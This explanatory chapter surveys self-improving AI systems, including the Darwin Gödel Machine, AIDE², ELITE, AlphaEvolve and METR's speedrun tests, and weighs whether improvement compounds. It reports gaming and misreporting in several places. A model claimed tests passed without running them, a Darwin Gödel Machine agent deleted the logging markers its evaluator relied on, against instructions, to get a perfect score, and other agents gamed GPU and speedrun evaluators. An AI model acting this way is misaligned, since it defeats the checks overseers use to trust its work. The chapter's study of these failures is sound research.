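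## The Darwin Gödel Machine and later agents that rewrite their own code

Eurisko favoured rules with high scores, and one of them, H59, got its score by crediting itself with other rules' work. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, so it does not need a track record to judge the change. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 results use formulas that refer to themselves.

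### Proof before change

The machine in *Gödel Machines* starts with ordinary problem-solving software, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting code and a utility function, which defines what the machine should maximise, such as its total future reward. As Schmidhuber explains in *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, the searcher goes through pairs of programs and possible proofs. When it finds a program with a valid proof that using it to rewrite the machine would raise utility, the machine makes the change. It can replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

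The machine must prove both that the new code beats the old and that switching now is better than searching longer for a different rewrite, so it can't get stuck on a small gain that rules out a larger one.

The guarantee only covers improvements that the machine can prove. This is feasible for some code. One can prove, for example, that a faster sorting routine gives the same output as a slower one in fewer steps. It is much harder to prove that a change will improve an agent built on a language model. Whether a new search tool would help the agent fix bugs depends on how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool and on which bugs people bring to it, and nobody has axioms for either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such a proof impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. They give the example of a testing tool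 that suits one set-up but confuses the agent in another.

Schmidhuber argued in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. But people improve software all the time without proving anything. They try a change, run tests and keep it if the results get better.

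*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) applied that approach to a language model's scaffold. It starts with a short program, the seed improver, which takes a piece of code, a way to score it and a language model, and returns a better version of the code. When it takes itself as input, its score is how much it improves other programs. If *I* is the improver, *û* that score and *L* the language model, round *t* is

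*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The improver changes from round to round, but *L* does not. STOP depends on the assumption that an improver that works well on ordinary programs will probably work well on itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a similar assumption.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing, and keeps many variants of itself instead of one, as evolution does. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of Python code around a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. An archive stores this agent and every working descendant. Each iteration then has five steps:

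1. **Choosing a parent.** The program picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Finding a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. **Editing.** The parent carries out the request on its own Python code, which produces a child.
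4. **Testing.** The child tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to 200 in total.
5. **Keeping.** The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight. For an agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, the weight is

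1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent with no children gets a selection weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and 0.047 if it solves a fifth. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. Every working agent keeps some chance of being chosen unless it solves every task, so the search can return to an old variant whose idea turns out to be useful later.

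An agent can change how it views files or how many attempts it makes, but not the weights of the language model that writes the code. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model to future work because of the cost. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are also fixed.

### What 80 iterations achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, which uses smaller exercises in six programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The best open-source agent with a checked score at the time solved 51.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of the tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

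Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent could only view or overwrite whole files, but its descendants could view a range of lines and replace a particular piece of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

The paper also reports ablations, which are repeat runs with one part of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
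|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without self-modification, in which the starting agent made every change to the agents' code, is the most direct test of whether the improver got better. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two thirds of the gain needed no improvement in the improver. The other 11 points are evidence that modified agents were better at improving agents. The proportion of children that could still edit code is further evidence, at 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% without self-modification.

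That evidence is limited. The ablations on SWE-bench appear to be single runs, and the full system cost more than twice as much as either of the two main ablations, which cost about $10,000 each. The full system cost about $730 per point gained, against about $530 when the starting agent did all the editing, although points are presumably harder to gain at higher scores. Self-modification also produced almost no improvement without the archive, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. People designed the archive, and the agents could not change it.

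The Polyglot scores depended heavily on the fixed model that solved the tasks, a small OpenAI model called o3-mini. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unmodified starting agent instead, it scored 32.0% on the full benchmark, more than o3-mini reached after 80 iterations. The evolved agent scored 33.3% with the same Claude model, only 1.3 points higher. The improvements on SWE-bench, however, were not specific to one model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of tasks and the starting agent 19.0%.

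### The agent that removed the markers

The paper's clearest case of gaming the evaluator comes from a separate experiment. Given a very long input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running anything. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. The agent's code added special markers to the log at every real tool call. The evaluator checked the model's own text for the same markers, which would show that the model was imitating a call, and gave a score from 0 to 2.

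After 150 iterations, the best genuine solution scored 1.67. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions had told it not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

This is the same kind of failure as Eurisko's H59, forty years later and with a much more capable system doing the editing. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the evaluator's code from the agents, and report that gaming was more frequent when they did not. Hiding it didn't remove the problem, because the agents could still see the logging code that the evaluator depended on. Anyone selecting by score alone would have kept the cheat and dropped the genuine solution.

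### Opening up the improver

Later systems made more of the process editable or changed how they choose parent agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by the success of its descendants. This better fits the aim of self-improvement, because an agent with an average score of its own may still produce excellent successors.

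*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses the assumption behind both STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine that an agent's skill at its task carries over to improving itself. There is no reason to expect this when the task is, say, grading mathematics. The paper's system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the whole modification procedure editable, so an agent can rewrite the part that produces its successors. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, reports that the evolved improver, held fixed and moved to grading Olympiad-level mathematics, produced an improvement of 0.630, while the starting agent produced none. This is better evidence than the 2025 ablation because the old and new improvers were tested on the same unfamiliar task. It shows that skill at improving can carry over to another field, but not that each improvement makes the next one easier.

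Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested that more directly. Their system, AIDE², has an inner agent that improves code for AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The inner agent sees public scores while it works, but the outer loop accepts a rewrite only if the inner agent does better on private data. Every version gets the same budget, so a rewrite can't be accepted just because it spends more.

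In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company Weco AI had developed by hand over two years. The final agent also equalled or beat the hand-built one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any task in the run. On tasks that involved writing fast code for graphics processors, the final agent gamed the evaluator in 32% of cases, down from 55% for the starting agent. When it found a test script that crashed whenever a single case failed, it repaired the script instead of exploiting it.

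However, Weco's hand-built agent did all the rewriting in that run, so the improved agent had not yet improved anything. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which they put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, then did the same with the hand-built agent. The evolved agent's average final score was 0.780, and the hand-built agent's was 0.782. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive, and a firmer answer would have cost too much. For now, the evolved agent is roughly as good an improver as the one that made it, and a self-sustaining loop would need it to be better.

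### The cost of checking

The ignition test was expensive because the only way to judge an improver was to run the agents it produced on many tasks, several times each. Ordinary rounds have the same problem. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how much of the cost of self-improvement goes on checking. They gave six methods the same streams of software tasks, using two language models with fixed weights. Five of the methods tried to learn from earlier tasks by changing their notes, skills or scaffold, and the sixth never changed. They counted every token, the short piece of text that a language model reads or writes and that providers charge for.

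In three of the more elaborate methods, rerunning the agent to check changes took 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tokens used for self-improvement. In every setting, these methods used more tokens to improve themselves than to do the tasks. On one stream of 89 tasks, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had and 182 million to do the tasks.

A simple alternative did at least as well in all four settings. After every four tasks, the agent reviewed any failures and revised a short note to itself, without checking the revision. On average, it was 4.7 points more accurate than an agent that never changed and used 3.6% more tokens. It used 66 to 71% fewer tokens than the three elaborate methods. The differences in accuracy were often small, and the comparison doesn't show whether later updates helped more than earlier ones.

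The cost of checking limits how fast improvements can compound. If checking takes 75% of the cost of a round, an improver that becomes twice as fast at everything else cuts the total by only an eighth, and even an infinitely fast one cuts it by only a quarter. At 93.6%, the most it could save is 6.4%. The loop can then become much faster only if checking also becomes cheaper. That may happen, because the agent's own code affects the cost of running it. The final AIDE² agent used prompts up to about 50 times shorter than the original's. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, though, the better agents cost more to run.

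One response is to stop testing agents on tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes ELITE, which makes seven different changes to copies of the same agent in each generation. The language model then reads all seven and writes one successor that combines the ideas that fit together. ELITE automatically checks that the new agent's code compiles and its basic functions work, but never measures how well the agent performs tasks.

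In ten generations, ELITE raised the score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6% on average. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and 88.3% with the same starting agent and the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but each needed about 800 task runs, while ELITE needed none.

| System | Cost of a run | Time | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified |
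|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 60.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | $45 | 43 hours | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | $30 | 16 hours | 88.3% | 65.3% |
| ELITE | $8 | 5 hours | 85.6% | 73.3% |

None of the systems used SWE-bench Verified (last column) during its run, and only ELITE improved much on it. The two systems that selected agents by their test scores seem to have improved more at the 60 tasks than at programming in general. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found better transfer between benchmarks in 2025, so the result may depend on the tasks and the model.

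ELITE still needs some checking. With the basic checks removed, it ended at 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, no better than where it started, and well below the starting agent on the other benchmarks. The 2025 experiment kept the original agent as the improver, but none of ELITE's ablations did, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from agents becoming better at changing themselves.

### A model that edits its own weights

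All of these systems change the scaffold. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights. The researchers blocked training, the usual way to change weights, so the model had to decide on an edit by reasoning, write a short program to make it, and test the result on practice maths problems.

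The model's most obvious fault was that it would often find the right result and then repeat a sentence until it ran out of space. In eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit five times and submitted one three times. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a particular type, and raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Fewer answers ran out of space after this edit, so the gain may have come mostly from helping the model to finish.

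The paper reports that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started again from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. The sessions were closer to eight separate attempts, with a better edit replacing a worse one. Even if the three submitted edits were unrelated, they would come out in rising order of accuracy one time in six by chance. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) sets up the missing step, in which the model makes an edit, keeps it if it helps on problems it has never seen, and then uses its edited weights to write the next one.

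Fan and colleagues also tried smaller models from the same family. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and broke themselves. The 9-billion model ran 18 tests and submitted its edit anyway, and its score fell from 47.5% to zero. Only the largest model consistently acted on its test results.

This looks a little like the threshold proposed in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*. The paper draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves, and conjectures that self-improvement has a similar lower limit. In its formal model, a system can keep modifying itself only if its first self-improving program can examine its own workings in a specified way. Given such a program, the paper's construction automatically produces an endless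 sequence of improved programs.

The sequence is endless by definition, so it is no evidence of how large the improvements would be or how long each would take. Four models from one family, with only a few sessions each, are weak evidence for a threshold. Larger models are better at many things, including reading a test result.

### Did later rounds gain more?

The longer runs give a mixed picture:

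| System | Rounds | Gain | Later rounds compared with earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench | progress continued, with setbacks at rounds 4 and 56 |
| AIDE² | 99 proposals, 7 accepted | 0.703 to 0.778 | 2 accepted in the first 6 proposals, 5 in the next 79, none in the last 14 |
| ELITE with DeepSeek V4 Flash, one run | 10, with 5 accepted | 60.0% to 86.7% on SWE-bench Pro | the first accepted change solved 13 more tasks, the other four together 3 more |
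| ELITE with Claude Opus 5.5 | 10, with 6 accepted | 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro | 1 more task after the first change, 4 more after the next two, 2 more after the last three |
| Self-Rewriting | 8, with 3 edits submitted | 57.2% to 63.8% in mathematics | edits improved, but did not build on one another |

None of the runs had gains that kept getting larger, and most of the clear patterns suggest diminishing returns. The best exception is ELITE with Claude Opus 5.5, which started from a well-developed agent with fewer easy faults to fix. The differences there are only a handful of tasks out of 60, so they could be due to chance.

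An optimist would say that this asks too much of small experiments. Within about eighteen months, automatic systems went from matching a hand-built open-source agent to beating a commercial one on several benchmarks, on a budget that a single research group can afford. Their improvements often carry over to a different model or task. Benchmarks also limit how much improvement can be measured, since an agent that already solves 85% of 60 tasks has only nine left to gain, however good it has become at improving itself. On this view the fixed model is a temporary limit, because AI companies keep releasing better models and the scaffold can be evolved again around each one.

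A sceptic could argue that most of the improvement comes from better models, which are developed outside the loop. The Polyglot result supports this, since replacing the model improved results more than 80 iterations of self-editing did. Noise in the test scores is another problem. AIDE² adopts whichever version has the best measured score, so a lucky result can make a worse agent the starting point for all later versions. Repeating the tests reduces that risk but requires more computation. Less thorough checks can let through changes that only look good, as with the agent that deleted its markers.

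Both sides would learn most from a larger version of the ignition test, in which the original improver and its evolved successor start from the same agent and have the same budget. Current evidence favours the sceptics when the underlying model is fixed. Agents can improve their own scaffolds, and sometimes get better at doing so, but the gains are soon limited by the model and by the resources needed to tell good changes from bad ones. Overcoming the model's limits requires training a better one, and AlphaEvolve has already found ways to speed up that training.

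## AlphaEvolve and the search for faster training code

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Google has used it on mathematics, chip design, data centres and the software that trains Gemini, its family of large language models. Gemini models write the code that AlphaEvolve proposes, so an AI is helping to find inefficiencies in the software used to train it. AlphaEvolve edits programs that people give it, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code.

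### How the search works

The person supplies a description of the problem, a working but unpolished program, and an evaluator that can score any replacement. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some earlier programs from its database and builds a prompt around them.
2. Language models propose changes to the code. Gemini Flash, the faster model, supplies many ideas, and Gemini Pro, the stronger one, supplies more considered suggestions.
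3. AlphaEvolve compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. The highest-scoring programs that work correctly join the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs, not only the highest-scoring ones. One method keeps the best program of each kind, short or long, simple or complex, because an approach that is second-best now may lead to better programs later. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive served the same purpose. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a mathematical search in which the system needed 15 successive changes to arrive at a procedure that found a new way to multiply small grids of numbers.

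### What a 23% faster routine is worth

Training Gemini involves multiplying grids of numbers so large that the software has to break each multiplication into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work in one important routine, which made that routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Both figures come from Google, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses through Google Cloud, and outsiders can't check them because Gemini's training code is private.

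The gap between 23% and 1% follows from a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Suppose a routine takes up a fraction *p* of a program's running time, and someone makes it *s* times as fast. The rest of the program takes as long as before, so the share of the total time saved is

*p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast finishes in 18.7% less time. If that saves 1% of the whole, the routine must have taken up 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5.3%, of the original training time. Making it infinitely fast would therefore save only 5.3%. (The 1% is a rounded figure. If the true saving was anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the routine's share was between about 3% and 8%.)

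Repeating the speed-up on the same routine would save less time each time. A second 23% speed-up would save about 0.8% of the original training time, and a third about 0.7%. To save much more, AlphaEvolve would have to find waste in many other parts of the program. The cost of checking each change similarly limits agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

The 1% saving in training time also does little to speed up AlphaEvolve. If training a Gemini model took 100 days, the next one would be ready a day sooner. Google DeepMind reports that optimising such a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, which would matter more than the 1% if engineers' time limits how soon the next model is ready. Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve as language models do, but it gives no measurement of whether a Gemini model trained with the faster code found the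 next improvement any sooner.

Some of AlphaEvolve's other gains affect AI development. A new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of FlashAttention, a routine common in language models, up to 32.5% faster by changing low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler. It used a language model to propose changes and timed the resulting code, which uncovered inefficiencies that the compiler's fixed rules had missed.

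### What AlphaEvolve has done since

By 2026 AlphaEvolve had many more uses. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied it to a wide range of mathematical problems, and in 2026 engineers used it to speed up encryption software on Google's own AI chips. Google DeepMind's 2026 update, as summarised on the developer news site daily.dev, credits AlphaEvolve with work on the circuits of the next generation of those chips and a 20% cut in redundant writing by Google's Spanner database. Using AlphaEvolve, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a transformer language model, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made one kind of model training four times as fast.

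The companies reported these figures without saying how well people had tuned the code beforehand. The searches behind Klarna's doubling and Google's 1% saving might have been equally good, since Google's engineers had presumably left less waste to find.

People still decide what the search is for, and that can be slow. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems worked for many months on the goals and scoring rules needed to get valid answers. They often noticed a missing constraint only after seeing early results. Amdahl's law applies to this work as well. If a project takes six months to specify and one month to search, an instant search would save only one of the seven months.

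### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Researchers can study repeated optimisation more easily on small models, because each experiment takes minutes. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, had an agent improve the training code of a small language model called nanochat. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), the code was 630 lines long. The agent repeatedly changed the code, trained the model for about five minutes on one graphics processor, and kept the change if the model got better at predicting text it had not seen. Karpathy called the system autoresearch.

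In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a saving of 11%. The agent found the changes on a 12-layer model, and they still worked on a 24-layer one.

Karpathy had not found these changes when he worked on the code himself, though nobody timed how long a person would need to find them. Most of them adjusted numerical settings. A few changed the random seed, the number used to start the program's random choices, and a gain from a luckier seed is unlikely to carry over to another model.

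Kahn pointed out that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. Critics also said that companies had long used automated searches, known as AutoML, to tune models. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He expects every leading laboratory to adopt the approach, with agents testing ideas on small models and moving the best to larger ones. He conceded that this is much more complex at scale, but called it "just engineering". His own result covers only the step from a very small model to a slightly larger one.

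### The NanoGPT contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of prediction error in the least time. All contestants use eight graphics processors, but the rules leave the training method open. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

In April 2026 a researcher at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified every record with the help of an AI coding agent. Most early gains came from ideas that contestants borrowed from published research, and later records relied more on invention. Relatively simple changes accounted for about 21-fold of the total speed-up, but one deep idea, Muon, had the widest influence. This new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October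 2024. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

Muon is a trick from a tiny model that carried over to a very large one. Many others will not, because the contest's model has only 124 million weights, and what helps it may be useless or harmful in a model a thousand times the size.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Two of these made training about 1.2% and 0.9% faster. A third came from an agent called Station, which found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as deep, but it judged recent human records to be much the same. It is also unclear how closely people directed the agents and how many failed runs they did not report.

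### The price of one per cent

In July, METR ran agents on the contest and compared their costs with people's. Two leading contestants told METR (2026) that they had spent 142 hours on six of their records, mostly on ideas that failed, for a combined 9.8% improvement. METR then estimated the work behind the other records and arrived at about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

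Each 1% improvement cost only around $200 before about the nineteenth record, because other researchers had already developed the ideas. After that, the cost stayed at roughly $2,500 while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR had expected later gains to cost more, and doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range. It also calls the estimates highly uncertain, since even the contestants had only rough notes of the time they spent.

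An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of computing, and started them from the contest's 78th record, a time of 85.56 seconds. The agents could not edit the timer or the program that checked the result. METR reran their best solutions at least 40 times, because run times vary by chance.

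The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on rechecking. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. These horizons depend heavily on what it costs people to get a 1% gain. If it cost them $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be only $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400.

The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the two models' ideas were good enough to adopt. He preferred GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training text, which the model had found by measuring how long each step took. He described others as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected two as brittle, one from each model, and METR regards these as a form of gaming the evaluator. One stopped training as soon as the error reached the target, which would not help anyone train a different model. Without the rejected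 ideas, the gain from Opus 4.8 falls to about 0.9% and that from GPT-5.5 to about 0.5%.

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, much as retesting made up most of the cost of the elaborate scaffold methods. METR attributes part of this to its own set-up, which gave the agents 32 processors to use continuously. The human contestants mostly worked on a single processor, and one said that ideas had been the bottleneck. GPT-5.5, by contrast, tried about 650 variants, most of which rearranged the same few settings.

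### From 3x to 52x

Another test appears to give a very different result. Each time Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, releases a new Claude model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

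By Amdahl's law, a 52-fold speed-up can leave at most 1/52 of the original running time, or 1.9%, unchanged. Claude must therefore have improved or replaced nearly all the code that took time, not just one routine that took 5% of it.

The starting code probably explains most of the difference from METR's result. At 16 hours for each 1%, a fourfold speed-up of the NanoGPT code would take a person more than 2,000 hours. The same speed-up of Anthropic's code took a working day, so that code must have contained a lot of waste that was easy to remove. People had already spent about 1,650 hours improving the contest code.

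Anthropic calls the result superhuman, which seems fair for speed on this kind of task. But its human comparison covers only eight hours of work, so it is unclear what an expert could achieve in a month. The company also set the goal and the checks in advance, and because the test used a small model, it gives no direct evidence of how far the speed-ups would carry over to training a full-sized Claude. Anthropic's company-wide productivity figures are more directly relevant to that question, but they have problems too.

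### Why the easy gains run out

A simple model accounts for both results. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. If the agent can reach a fraction *λ* of the apples, the share left on the tree is

*λ* × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

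where *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Spending on agents reduces only the first term.

In an invented example, a tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 40 of them. For every $1,000 spent, the agent picks half of the apples still within its reach, and a person picks a tenth of all the apples that remain.

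| Total spent | Apples picked by the agent alone | By a person alone | By the agent for $2,000, then a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| $3,000 | 35 | 27 | 37 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 | 49 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 | 70 |

The agent is well ahead at first, but the person catches up a little before $5,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon on this tree. They have then picked the same number of apples, but the agent's tree has only one or two left on the lower branches, while the person's still has some everywhere. Another $5,000 for the agent buys a single apple, so running an agent twice is not worth two people. The cheapest plan is to use the agent until its next $1,000 would bring in fewer apples than a person's, and then switch to the person.

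On this view, nobody had already optimised Anthropic's task, whereas people have been improving the NanoGPT code for two years. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents working on heavily optimised code were worth about a week of a professional's work in one passage and about a month in another. METR's July figure for Opus 4.8 is equivalent to about 22 hours.

The fixed height is too rigid for some of the evidence. In METR's runs, the newer models' returns diminished slowly, with no clear ceiling. Each doubling of their spending, well into the thousands of dollars, brought roughly the same additional gain. The fixed-height model also ignores the possibility that one person's discovery creates new easy improvements for agents to find, as Muon presumably did, since every new method brings settings to tune. It also covers only agents that work alone, and a researcher who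 uses an agent well might do better than either could alone.

### When a stronger model tries again

If the agent is limited by its reach, a stronger agent should find apples on a tree that a weaker one has finished with. In the example, suppose the first agent has spent $5,000 and has about one apple left within reach. A new model that can reach 60 of the 100 apples would pick about 11 with its first $1,000, while a person would pick about 6. Terence Tao expects something similar in mathematics, where AI systems have solved the easiest of a long list of open problems. He suggests that when models improve substantially, people will try again and solve a few more.

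METR's runs support this. All six models started from the same code, which already included a change found by an earlier agent. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved it, but GPT-5 could not. Opus 4.8 finished training after the 78th record appeared, so it might have remembered later solutions, but it showed no knowledge of any when METR asked. Still, METR ran each model only once, and the gains were small. METR also left out three newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's news report *METR introduces a new metric...*.

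Anthropic's results show a much larger effect, with speedups on the same task rising from 3 to 52 times across successive models. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a search is exhausted, because the company does not describe running Opus 4 on a large budget until it stopped finding improvements. An older model might have got further with more time, though METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that more money alone doesn't always help.

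Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect progress to come in jumps. Each new model finds the improvements it is capable of finding, the gains taper off, and people carry on the work until the next model arrives. This may look like smooth progress because companies release models so often. It would become recursive self-improvement only if the improvements made the next model better at finding more. The NanoGPT improvements don't do that by themselves, since a faster contest entry does not make GPT-5.5 a better programmer. AlphaEvolve did improve the training of the models it runs on, but only by 1%.

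Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version of the model in which the agent grows as it picks. If each apple makes it a centimetre taller, its growth speeds up without human help only where each extra centimetre brings more than one new apple within reach. They offer this as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how densely the apples grow higher up the tree. Economists address the same uncertainty by estimating how much more research each further software gain needs and comparing that with the extra research that better software makes possible.

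## A growth model of when improvement sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make that comparison for AI development as a whole. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people have used it for everything from a tool that helps to improve itself to a machine that needs no human help. They ask instead what would produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers, computing power and all other outside inputs stop growing.

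### From effort to efficiency to capability

The model has three links. Research effort produces better training methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so halving the computation doubles the efficiency. Training a model to match GPT-2 at predicting text took about 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019. With higher efficiency, the same computers can train more capable models, which add to the research effort.

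Past progress also affects discovery directly. A new method can give researchers a better starting point, or it can use up an easy idea and leave harder ones. The economist Charles Jones included this effect in a 1995 model of innovation, and the new model adds AI to it.

An elasticity measures the strength of each link. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises the rate of discovery by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6% through capability. If it also raises the rate of discovery directly by 0.5%, the total increase is 1.1%.

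Write *A* for efficiency, *C* for capability and *Ȧ* for the rate at which researchers add to efficiency. If *ε*(*Y*, *X*) is the elasticity of *Y* to changes in *X*, self-sustaining acceleration requires

*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

For improvement to sustain itself, the direct effect of past efficiency on new discoveries, plus the product of the two elasticities around the loop, must exceed 1. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage of what already exists. When efficiency is 1% higher, researchers have to add to it 1% faster to keep the same growth rate.

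### Below, at and above 1

Suppose efficiency takes a year to double for the first time and the total elasticity never changes.

| Total elasticity | First doubling | First ten doublings | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 year | 13.9 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.1 | 1 year | 7.5 years | 6 months |

Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although efficiency still rises a thousandfold in under fourteen years. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into fifteen years. If capability kept pace, it would become infinite in finite time, which is how some economists strictly define an intelligence explosion.

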